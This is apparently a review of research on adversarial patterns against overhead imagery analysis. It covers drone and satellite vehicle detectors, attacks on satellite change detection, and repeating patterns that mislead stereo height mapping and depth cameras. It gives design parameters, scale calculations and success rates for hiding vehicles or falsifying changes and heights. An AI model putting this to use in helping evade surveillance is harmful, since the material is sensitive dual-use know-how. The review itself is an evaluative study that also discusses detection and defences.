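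The large patch cut the aerial car model's mAP from 0.45 to 0.00 and the Humvee model's from 0.71 to 0.02. The aerial car model missed almost all the cars, with a recall of 0.01. The Humvee model still found most of the Humvees, with a recall of 0.73, but its precision collapsed because it also reported many objects that weren't there. An attacker trying to hide a Humvee would therefore usually have failed, despite the near-zero mAP.

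The satellite model was poor to begin with. Its mAP was 0.05, compared with about 0.22 for the baseline model that the xView contest organisers released and 0.28 for the winner. Its results are therefore weak evidence about a well-trained satellite detector.

For the physical test, the team printed patches on paper and fabric, in sizes from an A5 page to a sheet 4 ft (1.22 m) square. They fixed some to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others along its route. A drone filmed 22 videos of the Jeep driving around a desert property, mostly from 400 ft (122 m). The researchers found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. The detectors still marked the Jeep, though often as another type of vehicle, and reported no false objects on the patches.

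They then looked for a mistake in their procedure. The satellite model reported false objects in phone photographs taken close to the sheets, so printing had not ruined the patches. It detected nothing in a photograph of a blank white wall. A patch also worked when the team inserted it into a desert image with software. Size and lighting remained as possible causes. However, the model reported no false objects on the patches in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several attached, even though the camera was close.

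In a longer report on the same trial, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues write that the patches did disturb the detectors when the drone was low. At 100 ft (30 m), the Humvee and satellite models each drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. The effect disappeared above roughly that height. This conflicts with Hartnett and colleagues' statement that the physical patches caused neither false detections nor missed ones. Neither account describes a printed control pattern, so the boxes may have split only because a sheet covered part of the Jeep.

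### Sensitivity to scale

Hartnett and colleagues' design had undergone two large changes in size, so they suspected that scale had caused the failure. In a satellite image with a GSD of 0.3 m, a 160-pixel patch represents a square 48 m wide. The team printed it at one-fortieth of that width, about 1.2 m. The drone's distance then changed the patch's size in pixels.

In tests on edited images, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size, from 160 pixels to about 143, removed its effect completely. Resizing only the background by the same factor also removed the effect, so the loss of fine detail within the patch is probably not the whole explanation. These results are illustrated with a single satellite image, and other patches may be less fragile.

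The change in size was far greater in the desert. If the drone's camera had the 84° field of view that Shrestha and colleagues used to imitate a common drone, each pixel of standard high-definition video shot straight down from 400 ft would cover about 11 cm of ground. The 4 ft sheet would span only about 11 pixels, or 7% of the 160 pixels at which the team had designed the smaller patch. Each video pixel would average an area of about 15 by 15 patch pixels. The drone would have had to fly about 8 m above the patch for it to span the original 160 pixels.

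On the same assumption, the sheet would have spanned about 43 pixels from 100 ft, or 27% of its design size. A patch that stops working at 89.5% should not work at that size, which is another reason to suspect that the split boxes came from covering part of the Jeep.

The design's scale would vary less when seen from a satellite than from a drone that climbs and dives. Czaja and colleagues expected only modest changes in distance for a satellite looking nearly straight down, but still treated scale as important. Tilting the view also shrinks a pattern in the image, because each pixel covers more ground. At about 19° off-nadir, well within the normal range of viewing angles, the pattern's size in pixels along the look direction is 89.5% of what it would be from directly overhead. Resampling the image onto a regular map grid restores the pattern's size in pixels, but not the lost detail.

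### Why an earlier drone test did better

Du and colleagues also used printed sheets about a metre wide, and some of these sheets lowered a detector's scores by more than 70%. The two trials differed in nearly every other important way.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images used for design | 780 and 500 photographs from the two test sites | Existing overhead images from other places |
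| Patch size during design | Close to its true size beside a car, varied at random | Fixed in pixels, except for one patch |
| Height of test camera | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly 122 m |
| Goal of the design | Lower the highest objectness score | Raise the detector's total loss |
| Target model | One YOLOv3 car detector | Four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Evidence of success | A lower average score | Visible errors in the frames |

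The most important difference seems to be the patch size used during design. Du and colleagues pasted each patch into their training images at roughly the size it would have on a real car, so the design never relied on detail that would disappear at that scale. Their detector was trained on images with a GSD of 15 cm. If the cars in the test appeared at a similar scale, the roof sheet covered only about 8 by 6 pixels. A pattern this small may therefore have some effect if the attacker designs it for that size.

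The RAND team varied the scale of only one patch, the smaller one for the satellite model, between half and twice its original size, and saw no improvement. But a sheet that appears at about 7% of its design size is far outside that range, so the result is weak evidence about whether a better range would have helped. Their loss also lacked the smoothness term that strengthened Woo and Lee's patches in edited images.

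Du and colleagues could also adapt their patches to the light, road surface and parked cars at the test site. Simulations by Shrestha and colleagues show how much such adaptation can help. When they designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 images, the decals succeeded on every image and removed 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal from the model's output. A single decal designed for many vehicles and views succeeded on 42% of those images and removed 3% of those pixels. The separate decals are a best case, because the researchers tested each one on the image it was designed for and left out the simulated effects of printing.

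The two studies also had different goals. Du and colleagues tried only to make cars less detectable, whereas the RAND patches tended to create false objects, which would draw attention to any vehicle carrying them. Hartnett and colleagues recognised this and put patches on the Jeep mainly to film them against many backgrounds.

Missing knowledge of the target does not explain the failure, because each patch was tested on the model it was designed for as well as on the other three. Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate digital test on a classifier of tiny everyday photographs. An attack cut its accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the model, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its structure nor its training data. How well the vehicles matched the training data may have mattered more. Du and colleagues tested their attack on cars using a car detector, while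 none of the RAND models had a label for a Jeep.

Du and colleagues counted any fall in a car's average score, while the RAND team looked for visible errors. This difference makes the contrast between their results look sharper than it was, because some of the score reductions were probably too small to hide the car.

### Is the threat overstated?

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat from adversarial examples "may be overstated". They acknowledge that their evidence is limited because they trained each model for only one to eight hours on a graphics card, tried one attack method, and judged some results by eye. They suspect that even a better-funded attempt would struggle to produce a patch that worked in a wide range of conditions, but say this is conjecture.

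The best objection to the desert trial is that it tested patches poorly suited to the images the drone would take. An attacker targeting a particular site can collect overhead images of it, choose a pattern size from the expected GSD, and vary the scale around that value. Du and colleagues did much of this and got large score reductions. For a satellite attack, the images could come from the satellite's own archive. The trial therefore does not show that a tailored pattern would fail.

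But this reply does not establish that a tailored pattern would work from orbit. Du and colleagues flew no higher than 60 m and used no printed control pattern. Shrestha and colleagues designed for a stated GSD and printer, but their success in simulation fell almost to zero by 63 m. Hartnett and colleagues seem right that earlier demonstrations gave too little reason to expect success from overhead, but calling physical attacks "entirely ineffective" is too strong as a general verdict.

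Zhang and colleagues also doubt the threat because a patch would have to fool the detector in nearly every frame. Even at a 99% success rate, the detector would find the vehicle about once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is unlikely when the frames are nearly identical. The argument is also weaker for satellites, because with one usable image a day, the same success rate would mean one detection every 100 days on average.

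### Evidence from orbit

No one appears to have published a test of an adversarial pattern placed on the ground and photographed from a satellite. Czaja and colleagues describe their experiments on satellite images as "purely digital". Hartnett and colleagues also used software to insert patches into their satellite images. Their printed sheets, like those of Du and colleagues, were photographed only from drones, a building or close range.

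Satellites have recorded large, high-contrast artificial patterns, including the black and white targets engineers use to measure sharpness and logos that advertisers made big enough to see from space. These images don't show whether an adversarial pattern would survive the atmosphere, the optics and the processing well enough to change a model's output. To test that, someone would have to image an adversarial pattern and a control pattern of the same size, preferably on several passes.

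### Cost, wear and visibility

Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need patterns at least the size of football fields to overcome the loss of scale at long range. This agrees with the size of a 160-pixel patch at 0.3 m per pixel, which would be 48 m wide, since an American football field is about 49 m wide. But 160 pixels was a design choice, and nobody has established the minimum that would work. If 40 pixels were enough, the pattern would be 12 m wide and cover 144 m², one-sixteenth of the area.

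A 48 m square has the same area as about 2,300 of Du and colleagues' roof sheets. Printed on their 160 g/m² paper, it would weigh about 370 kg. Paper would not last outdoors, and a durable material would weigh more. At an assumed price of $10 per square metre, the printed material would cost about $23,000, excluding transport and installation. At the same price, a 160-pixel patch for a 10 m sensor would cost about $26 million. Planting or clearing land in 10 m blocks would be more plausible than printing, but would offer far fewer colours.

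More practical designs may also be less effective. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) compares vehicle camouflage in synthetic aerial images. Unrestricted textures were highly effective, while textures restricted to practical designs were easier to apply but worked less well. Changing the vehicle's shape as well recovered much of the lost effectiveness, but this requires building and attaching extra parts.

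Size also limits which targets a pattern can protect. A vehicle cannot carry a 48 m sheet, so Zhang and colleagues regard such patterns as feasible only for targets that rarely move. Someone with that much material could simply cover the target, since a plain 48 m sheet would hide a 40 m airliner. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial pattern poses a distinct threat only if it performs at least as well as ordinary camouflage or decoys, but they did not test this.

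Nobody appears to have measured how a large adversarial pattern wears outdoors. In the desert trial, glare and dust from the Jeep changed how the patches looked within a day of filming. Small tears and stains would matter less from orbit, because each pixel averages them with their surroundings. Fading and an even layer of dust would do more damage, because they reduce contrast across the whole pattern.

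Large patterns are also easy to notice. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten trained a detector to find the patches themselves. He pasted ten published designs into 1,667 satellite image tiles at random sizes and positions, keeping a fifth of the tiles for validation. On a separate set of 1,029 images, the detector had an F1 score of 0.999. The training and test images contained the same ten designs, so the result does not show that the detector would find an unfamiliar one. But once an analyst has identified a pattern, reusing it elsewhere could reveal the sites it was meant to hide.

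## False and missed changes between two dates

Change-detection software compares images of one place from two dates, so a pattern's effect depends on whether it appears in the earlier image, the later one or both. The most detailed attack study edited image files rather than placing patterns on the ground. Edits too slight to see made six models mislabel most of what had really changed, but the results show little about what a printed sheet could do.

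### How a model compares two images

The model receives a co-registered pair of images. *ChangeDINO* (Cheng and Hsu, 2026) describes two common designs. An early-fusion model stacks the images into one, so two colour images become a single image with six values per pixel. A Siamese model runs the same network on each image separately. The network turns each location and its surroundings into a set of numbers called features, and the model then compares the features from the two dates.

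The simplest models only label each pixel as changed or unchanged. Semantic change detection also gives the type of change, such as cropland to building. A typical semantic model produces a land-cover map for each date and a third map of the pixels that changed. Its final output keeps the land-cover labels only where the change map marks a change.

### A pattern in one image or in both

Take a Siamese model that subtracts the earlier features from the later ones, and consider a spot just outside a pattern but close enough for the pattern to affect its features. Let a₁ and a₂ be the features of that spot on the two dates without the pattern, and let b₁ and b₂ be what the pattern adds to them. If the effects simply add up, the difference is

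$$(a_2 + b_2) - (a_1 + b_1) = (a_2 - a_1) + (b_2 - b_1)$$

The term a₂ − a₁ comes from the scene. If someone lays the pattern between the passes, b₁ is zero and b₂ remains in full. It can make an unchanged scene appear changed, or hide a real change if it cancels a₂ − a₁. If the pattern is present on both dates and looks the same, b₁ and b₂ cancel, and the pattern has no effect at that spot.

The effects of a pattern present on both dates would cancel only partly, because real networks do not simply add effects and a pattern rarely looks identical on two passes. Still, such a pattern should generally affect the surrounding area less than one that appears or disappears between the dates. Any opaque sheet present on both dates hides all change directly underneath it, whatever its design.

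A single sheet can produce all of these cases. Suppose a satellite images a site on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, and software compares each image with the one before. Someone lays a sheet after Monday's pass and removes it after Friday's. The sheet is in the later image of the first pair, both images of the second, and the earlier image of the third. If the software mistook the sheet for a roof, it would report a new building on Wednesday and a demolition on Sunday.

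### Hidden, invented and mistyped changes

Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (August 2026), define a separate rate for each kind of error. For each pixel, let C be 1 if the ground really changed and 0 if it did not. Let Ĉ be the model's answer on the original images and C̃ its answer on the altered ones. T is the true type of change, meaning the land cover before and after, and T̃ is the type the model gives on the altered images. With # for the number of pixels that meet a condition,

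$$R_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{\#\{C=1,\ \hat{C}=1,\ \tilde{C}=0\}}{\#\{C=1,\ \hat{C}=1\}}$$

$$R_{\text{invented}} = \frac{\#\{C=0,\ \tilde{C}=1\}}{\#\{C=0\}}$$

$$R_{\text{mistyped}} = \frac{\#\{C=1,\ \tilde{C}=1,\ \tilde{T}\neq T\}}{\#\{C=1,\ \tilde{C}=1\}}$$

The hidden rate is the share of changes found correctly without the attack that the model misses under attack. The invented rate is the share of unchanged ground that the model marks as changed. Among the real changes that the model still finds, the mistyped rate is the share that it labels with the wrong type. A change from cropland to building counts as mistyped if the model gets either type wrong.

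The rates of false and missed changes cannot be added or compared directly because the first is a share of the unchanged pixels and the second is a share of the changed ones. In a 256 × 256-pixel image where 5% of the ground changed, about 3,300 pixels changed and 62,300 did not. At a false-change rate of 10%, about 6,200 unchanged pixels would be marked as changed, nearly twice the number that actually changed.

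Only the hidden rate accounts for the model's predictions before the attack. The other two include errors the model would have made anyway, and Yu and colleagues do not report those two rates for unaltered images. An invented rate of 5% could therefore consist entirely of errors the model makes without the attack.

### The attack on six models

Yu and colleagues tested six semantic change-detection models on about 10,300 image pairs from four public datasets. HiUCD-Mini and SECOND show cities, JL1 shows cropland, and LandsatSCD shows arid land. Two of the models are convolutional networks, which build features from neighbouring pixels. Two are transformers, which relate distant parts of an image directly, and two are state-space models, which carry information along a sequence of image regions.

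The attack was digital and white-box, and it used the correct label of every pixel. It applied a separate set of changes to each of the two images, altering each colour value by at most 2/255, or two levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. It started from random changes and took ten steps of 0.5/255.

The researchers measured the damage with F-scores, given here out of 100. The main score counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model finds the change and gives the right land cover. The location score leaves out land cover. The table shows averages over the four datasets when the attack alters both images to lower the main score.

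| Model | Main score before | Main score after | Location score before | Location score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 61.5 | 10.8 | 71.4 | 53.0 |
| EGMSNet | 74.3 | 8.4 | 80.1 | 60.9 |
| BGSNet | 70.6 | 8.0 | 76.6 | 52.3 |
| CPGNet | 75.2 | 8.2 | 80.1 | 57.5 |
| ChangeMamba | 76.0 | 8.3 | 81.0 | 57.8 |
| FoBa | 73.5 | 11.3 | 78.4 | 58.3 |

Yu and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the relative fall in a score, not the share of cases in which an attack achieves its goal. They calculate the fall on each dataset and then average the four results, so their percentages differ slightly from those implied by the table. By their measure, the main score fell by 85% to 90% and the location score by 23% to 32%.

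Dividing the main score by the location score roughly estimates the share of detected change that a model labels with the correct land cover. That share fell from 86–94% before the attack to 14–20% after it. An analyst who looked only at the outlines of the changed areas could still find the map believable.

### Location was not robust

The smaller fall in the location score is weak evidence that models are good at finding change under attack, because this attack was not aimed at location. When Yu and colleagues aimed it at the change map instead, with the same limit on pixel changes, the location score fell by 70% to 86%.

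For example, FoBa's location score on HiUCD-Mini fell by 1.5% when the attack targeted the typed result and by 98.3% when it targeted the change map. A defender who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the change map was almost immune to attack.

Attacking the change map also cut the main score by 73% to 89%, because a change that the model misses can't have the right type. For FoBa, this lowered the main score slightly more than attacking that score directly. Attacking only the land-cover maps was less effective, cutting the main score by 59% to 75%. Combining all three goals cut it by 78% to 85%, which was less than the direct attack achieved on every model. The combined attack has to divide the same small pixel changes between the three goals.

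### What kinds of errors the models made

The next table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the six models under the main attack.

| Dataset | GSD | Hidden | Invented | Mistyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiUCD-Mini | 0.1 m | 2–19% | 5–18% | 99–100% |
| JL1 | 0.75 m | 2–44% | 18–67% | 97–100% |
| LandsatSCD | 30 m | 16–35% | 4–24% | 70–91% |
| SECOND | 0.5–3 m | 3–32% | 24–47% | 95–99% |

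Mistyped change is the main error, partly because the attack targeted types and partly because a change counts as mistyped if either of its two labels is wrong. The other error rates depend heavily on the model. On JL1, HRSCD4 marked 67% of the unchanged ground as changed and missed only 6% of the changes it had previously found. For FoBa, the figures were 20% and 44%.

Accuracy before the attack helps show how many invented changes were new. HRSCD4 got about 15% of JL1 pixels wrong before the attack, counting all errors, so the attack must have caused most of its 67% invented rate. FoBa got 5.1% of HiUCD-Mini pixels wrong before the attack and had an invented rate of 5.2% after it, so nearly all of those invented changes could have been there already.

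None of these figures measures how well an attacker could hide one building. The attack was designed to cause any error in the image, including false alarms that would draw attention to the site. Hiding a building would require an attack that suppressed change in one place without affecting the rest of the map, and Yu and colleagues did not test targeted attacks.

### Altering only one image

In another test, Yu and colleagues attacked only one image of each pair. The table shows how far the main score fell, first for both dates together and then for each date's labels. The ranges again cover the six models.

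| Image altered | Both dates together | Labels for earlier date | Labels for later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier only | 60–73% | 84–91% | 30–59% |
| Later only | 53–70% | 25–58% | 82–89% |
| Both | 85–90% | 86–91% | 84–90% |

The score for the untouched date's labels also fell, by between a quarter and three-fifths. Some of this effect is built into the task, because the same change map determines which land-cover labels the model keeps on both dates, so an error in the map affects both. Features from the two images also mix inside the network. The experiment does not separate these causes.

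The researchers also altered both images while targeting only one date's labels. That date's score fell by 89% to 96%, and the other date's fell by 42% to 71%. An operator therefore cannot assume that labels for an old, trusted image are safe if the software produces them by comparing that image with a new one.

For all six models, altering the earlier image did slightly more damage on average than altering the later one, but some individual tests showed the opposite. For example, CPGNet's main score on SECOND fell by 68% when the earlier image was altered and by 80% when the later one was. These results give little reason to think that either date is inherently more vulnerable.

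The subtraction example helps explain why altering both images works best. If an attacker can change a feature by at most β in each image, altering one image changes the difference by at most β, while altering both in opposite directions can change it by up to 2β. An attacker who leaves a single sheet in place cannot deliberately alter the two images in opposite directions.

### Noise, misalignment and unfamiliar models

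Random noise lowered the main score by no more than 0.05% on average. This shows that the models tolerate slight noise, but it is a weak control for the attack because the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5/255, a quarter of the maximum change allowed in the attack. Random changes of the full 2/255 at every pixel would have been a fairer comparison.

To test the effect of misalignment, Yu and colleagues randomly shifted each image by −1, 0 or 1 pixel horizontally and vertically. The two images could end up to two pixels apart in either direction, and they stayed aligned in about one case in nine. The main score fell by 1.4% to 3.2% on average, with the largest falls on LandsatSCD (4% to 8%) and falls of less than 0.5% on SECOND.

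These models can therefore handle small alignment errors in ordinary scenes, but the test does not cover the sharp edges of a high-contrast marking.

The damage also depended on how the attack searched for its changes. A single large step cut the main score by 47% to 60%, while ten small steps cut it by 85% to 90%. A method that tried to make one wrong label rank above the correct one at each pixel cut it by 67% to 76%. Defenders who test only the single-step attack would underestimate the risk from an attacker with full access.

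Changes designed on one model transferred poorly to others, lowering that model's own main score by 88% on average but the scores of the other five by only 4.4%. The largest drop between different models was 27%, from CPGNet to BGSNet, and on SECOND alone it reached 53%. These two models have the same encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features. An attacker who knew which encoder the target used might therefore have a better chance, though the drop from BGSNet to CPGNet was only 13%.

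Yu and colleagues warn against treating this result as proof that a private model is safe, because they did not test methods designed to improve transfer or attacks that query the target. The result may also apply only to faint changes spread over a whole image. The visible ground patterns that Lian and colleagues designed for aircraft detectors transferred much better in some cases.

### Why the figures do not apply to ground patterns

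A LandsatSCD image in the study is 416 pixels wide, with pixels 30 m apart. To reproduce the attack on the ground, someone would have to recolour about 156 km² of dry land, following a separate instruction for each pixel, and then recolour it differently before the satellite's next pass.

The colour changes would also have to be very precise. If the scale from 0 to 255 covers reflectances from 0 to 0.5, two steps are a difference of about 0.004, roughly a quarter of the 0.015 error allowed in the earlier Sentinel-2 example. Ordinary differences in haze between passes could easily be larger than the intended colour changes.

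The attack program also had both finished images before it changed anything, whereas someone who lays a sheet after the first pass has at most the earlier image. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) tries to reduce the difference between a patch's design and how it looks when photographed by matching its appearance to the imaging conditions of its background. Its tests used aerial object detection in computer-generated 3D scenes, so they do not show how a patch would look from orbit on two dates.

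Unlike the digital attack, which is limited to changes of two brightness steps, a ground pattern can be black or white, though only within its own borders. The digital figures are therefore not an upper bound on the effect a pattern could have on the area around it.

Deciding what counts as an error is also a problem. A digital edit leaves the ground as it was, so the correct answer stays the same, but a new sheet on bare soil is a real change, and a model is right to mark it. If the model is supposed to report only buildings, marking the sheet is an error, but the sheet's pattern may not have caused it. *Advancing Weakly-Supervised Change Detection in Satellite Images via Adversarial Class Prompting* (2025) shows a model trained with limited labels mistaking ordinary large trucks for building changes.

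### An attack on building change detection

Yu and colleagues cite one attack intended for physical use, *Towards Generalizable Physical Attacks against Remote Sensing Building Change Detection* by Hao, Dang and Li (2025). According to Yu and colleagues, the attack places patches only in the later image, which corresponds to laying out a sheet between two satellite passes. It targets models that check for building changes and output "changed" or "unchanged". They say it disrupted the models' ability to locate change, but they give no success rates and do not say whether anyone printed a patch or photographed one from above.

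The word "physical" in the title may mean only that someone could print the patch, even if every test pasted it into an existing image. Guo and colleagues observe that researchers evaluate most physical attacks digitally, and that the lack of real-world testing is worse in remote sensing because scale and imaging conditions vary so much.

Buildings are in some ways better targets than vehicles. At a GSD of 0.3 m, a roof 20 m square spans about 67 pixels, while the longer side of a car-roof sheet spans about four. The owner also controls the whole roof and can leave a pattern there for months. At Sentinel-2's 10 m resolution, however, the same roof spans only two pixels, too few for a detailed design.

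Making a model detect a false building is probably easier than hiding a real one. A false building needs only a marking that resembles a roof, and the truck example suggests that some models are easy to fool. To hide a new building, the pattern would have to make its roof produce nearly the same features as the ground in the earlier image. The building's walls and shadow would still be new, and their appearance would change between satellite passes in ways that a flat pattern cannot copy.

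## Errors in image matching and terrain height

A repeating pattern can make height-mapping software match the wrong points between two satellite images, and one wrong match can raise or lower the computed surface by several metres. Printed patterns have caused such errors with cameras a few metres away, although simple repeating patterns had surprisingly little effect. No one appears to have published a test of an adversarial pattern on satellite height measurement or co-registration.

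### How two images give a height

A satellite can take both images in one pass by turning its camera as it flies over. *Deep S2P* (Masquil, Ehret and colleagues, 2026) adapted an open-source height-mapping program to use neural networks and tested it on WorldView-3 pairs taken 11 seconds apart on average, with 5° to 45° between the two lines of sight.

The program first resamples the images so that each ground point lies on the same row in both, a step called rectification. Rectification uses the camera model supplied with each image, which converts a latitude, longitude and height into a pixel position. Most satellite sensors record an image line by line as they move, so the possible positions in the second image of a point seen in the first form a curve, as *A New Stereo Benchmarking Dataset for Satellite Images* (2019) explains. Programs cut the images into tiles small enough to treat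 the curve as straight.

The program then matches the two images. For each pixel x in the first image, it tries a range of shifts d along the row and computes a matching cost C(x,d) for each shift. The cost is low if the surroundings of x resemble the surroundings of x − d in the second image. Classical programs compare small blocks of pixels, while neural networks compare learned features. Both then use neighbouring pixels to refine the costs before choosing a shift.

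The last step converts the shift into a height. A point at height h appears displaced by h tan θ in each image. If the satellite looks forward for one image and back for the other, the displacements have opposite directions, and the total shift on the ground is

$$p = h(\tan\theta_1 + \tan\theta_2) = h \cdot \frac{B}{H}$$

The height is the measured shift p divided by the base-to-height ratio B/H, where B is the distance between the two camera positions and H is the satellite's altitude.

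### Why repetition creates false matches

Suppose a pattern repeats every s pixels along the row. A point s pixels from the correct match then looks just like it, so

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for every whole number n that keeps the match inside the pattern. The program has several equally good candidates, and each one gives a different height.

Take stripes with a period of 3 m in images with a GSD of 0.3 m, so that s is 10 pixels. Let the satellite look 14° forward and then 14° back, which gives a base-to-height ratio of 0.5. If the program matches a stripe to its neighbour, the shift is wrong by 3 m and the height is wrong by 3/0.5 = 6 m. The same mistake has a larger effect when the two views are closer together:

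| Angle between views | Base-to-height ratio | Height error from one 3 m period |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.09 | 34 m |
| 28° | 0.5 | 6 m |
| 45° | 0.83 | 3.6 m |

Only repetition along the row matters. If the 3 m stripes cross the row at 45°, their period along it is 4.2 m and the error grows to 8.5 m. Stripes parallel to the row don't repeat along it, but they also provide no detail to match. The satellite's track largely determines the direction of the rows, so an attacker who doesn't know the track would need a pattern that repeats in two directions. Stripes too fine for the pixels would also alias, producing false stripes that could shift between the two images by an amount unrelated to height.

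An error of 6 m is large by the standards of current software. *s2p-hd* (Amadei, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2025) reports typical (root-mean-square) errors of 0.84 m on one public dataset and 2.62 m on another. But an average over a whole map would not reveal a small area of 6 m error, because a 12 m square that is wrong by that much raises the mean error of a one-square-kilometre map by less than a millimetre.

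### Safeguards and their limits

Most programs penalise neighbouring pixels that have different shifts, because real surfaces are mostly smooth. For a patterned sheet on level ground, the true match produces no jump at the edge and the false one produces a 6 m jump all the way round. If the matching costs are equal, even a small penalty settles the choice correctly. The false match would have to look better than the true one by some amount ε per pixel. For a square N pixels wide, with a penalty P for each pixel of its border, the false match wins only if

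$$\varepsilon N^2 > 4NP, \quad \text{or} \quad N > \frac{4P}{\varepsilon}$$

A larger pattern is therefore harder to correct this way. But a flat, matte sheet has the same colours in both images, so simple block matching can choose the false match over the true one only because of noise, resampling or uneven lighting. A neural network could choose the false match even without these, because its learned features may respond to the pattern in unexpected ways.

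Smoothness assumptions can also favour the wrong match. If a flat roof 6 m high is covered from edge to edge by the same 3 m pattern, its true shift relative to the ground is 3 m. A match one period off therefore puts the roof at ground level, with no jump in height at its edges. The walls, the shadow and the strip of ground hidden behind the building would still conflict with that match. This case seems untested, but it is consistent with a general warning in *Meaningful Matches in Stereovision* (Sabater, Almansa and Morel, 2011) that smoothness methods can create or spread errors where their assumptions do not suit the scene.

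Another safeguard is to match shrunken copies of the images first, then search at full resolution only near the resulting match. If the program shrinks the images in the example tenfold, each pixel averages one complete period of the stripes, so they turn a uniform grey. The program must then use the sheet's outline and surroundings to locate it to within 1.5 m, so that the full-resolution search starts nearest the right stripe. This may fail if the sheet is very large, the ground around it is bare, or the pattern also repeats at a coarser scale.

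The benefit of this coarse-to-fine search also depends on how well the images are rectified, or aligned. *A Comparative Evaluation of SGM Variants* (2019) tested versions of semi-global matching (SGM), a classical method that adds up matching costs and smoothness penalties along several directions. On repetitive textures such as a carpet, all versions did about equally well with perfect rectification, but the coarse-to-fine versions did better when rectification was imperfect.

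Extra views reduce the ambiguity. With a base-to-height ratio of 0.5, the false heights in the example lie 6, 12, 18 m and so on above and below the true one. A second pair with a ratio of 0.3 puts them at 10, 20, 30 m and so on. The only heights common to both pairs are the true one and those wrong by a multiple of 30 m. The choice of ratios matters, since a second pair at 0.25 would share the false heights at 12 and 24 m. Okutomi and Kanade (1993), in *A Multiple-Baseline Stereo*, added up the matching errors from several camera pairs and showed that the total has one clear minimum at the correct position, even for repetitive patterns. However, large-scale mapping often uses only two images, and views from other dates differ in light and season. *SeasonStereo* is one recent attempt to make matching robust to such changes.

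Existing terrain maps limit the search but are usually too coarse to catch a 6 m error. Amadei and colleagues' program uses one to set an initial range of heights, then refines the range with matched landmarks from each tile and its eight neighbours. If the landmarks' heights span less than 300 m, the program keeps them all. Otherwise, it discards any that are more than 250 m from the median. These limits are wide because an earlier version of the program sometimes set the range too narrowly and cut off tall buildings. A range narrow enough to exclude a false 6 m rise would also exclude a real two-storey house.

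Programs can also check each match individually. Masquil and colleagues match the images in both directions and discard a pixel if the two results differ by more than two pixels. This check catches a jump to the neighbouring stripe in one direction, because the results then differ by 10 pixels, but misses it if the program makes the same mistake in both directions. Sabater and colleagues reject a block that closely resembles other blocks on its own row, which they say easily removes mismatches on repeated patterns.

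Rejecting a match leaves a gap in the height map, which may be enough for an attacker. If the software fills the gap using the height of the surrounding ground, a patterned roof could disappear from the map without any wrong matches. The gap might not look suspicious either, since MonSter, one of the networks Masquil and colleagues tested, left about 12% of points empty on favourable image pairs and 39% on difficult ones.

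### Patterns that mislead stereo cameras

Most experiments on this problem involve self-driving cars and robots that compute distance from two side-by-side cameras. The early attacks edited the images. *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations Across Different Architectures and Datasets* (2022) raised the share of badly matched pixels from 1% to as much as 87% by altering both images.

Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, asked whether repetition would work when confined to a patch. In a digital test on street scenes, they pasted patches into pairs of images and ran RAFT-Stereo, a widely used neural network. In their example, the patch was 7 m from the cameras:

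| Patch layout | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 7.1 m |
| Repetition with horizontal gaps | 7.2 m |
| Repetition with vertical gaps | 12.7 m |
| Repetition with gaps in both directions | 14.1 m |

Plain repetition also had little effect at other distances. The equation for matching cost is still right, but a network that also uses the patch's border and surroundings can usually choose the correct candidate. The gaps were less effective on patches close to the cameras, and the best spacing varied.

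Xing and colleagues therefore used a program to design the gaps and the texture together. It optimised one tile, which they repeated five times across and four times down a patch of 0.89 by 1.26 m. One penalty pushed each pixel towards black or white, and another favoured smooth areas. They aimed for a shift of zero, which would make the patch appear infinitely far away. They counted the attack as successful at a pixel only if the pixel's shift was both badly wrong and close to zero. By that measure, the attack succeeded at 97% of the patch's pixels on one network, 92% on a second and 55% on a third. A patch made from the 2022 attack succeeded at 8%, 5% and 6%, though Xing and colleagues acknowledge that its designers never meant it for this use.

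The printed patch also appeared too far away, but the errors were smaller. Xing and colleagues attribute this to changes in lighting and their makeshift equipment, a single phone that they moved 30 cm by hand between photographs. The patch also disrupted a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense D435i, including at different angles. Xing and colleagues show pictures of both physical tests but give no error rates for them.

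### Searching a dictionary of patterns

In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) first showed that patches optimised pixel by pixel transfer badly from one network to another. They tried 72 combinations in which the patch was designed on one network and tested on a different one. In at least 85% of them, the patch caused errors in less than a tenth of its own area.

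Their alternative, PatchHunter, is a black-box attack that chooses from about 44,000 combinations of nine visual attributes, including shape, colour, texture, repetition, blur and whether the patch has holes. For 800 rounds, a learning program tries a combination, measures how many pixels the network gets wrong, and uses the result to choose the next combination.

The best pattern for each of nine networks caused errors in 62% to 90% of the patch's area on new street images. Seven of these patterns have dense holes, eight have repeated blocks and eight are free of blur, although Liu and colleagues write that all nine share dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges. The best pattern for MonSter was a plain white sheet with a regular grid of holes. Repetition creates several candidate matches, and holes break the assumption that neighbouring pixels lie at similar distances.

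For the physical test, the researchers drove a small vehicle with two cameras 30 cm apart towards printed patches of about 0.8 by 1.2 m. The patches caused errors in 91% of their area at 2 to 4 m, 67% at 4 to 6 m, 37% at 6 to 8 m and 22% at 8 to 10 m. For pixel-optimised patches, the figure fell from 44% to 8% over the same range. The researchers used the network's own output as the reference, after colouring in the patches by software, and did not measure distance independently. They also used no ordinary sheet as a control.

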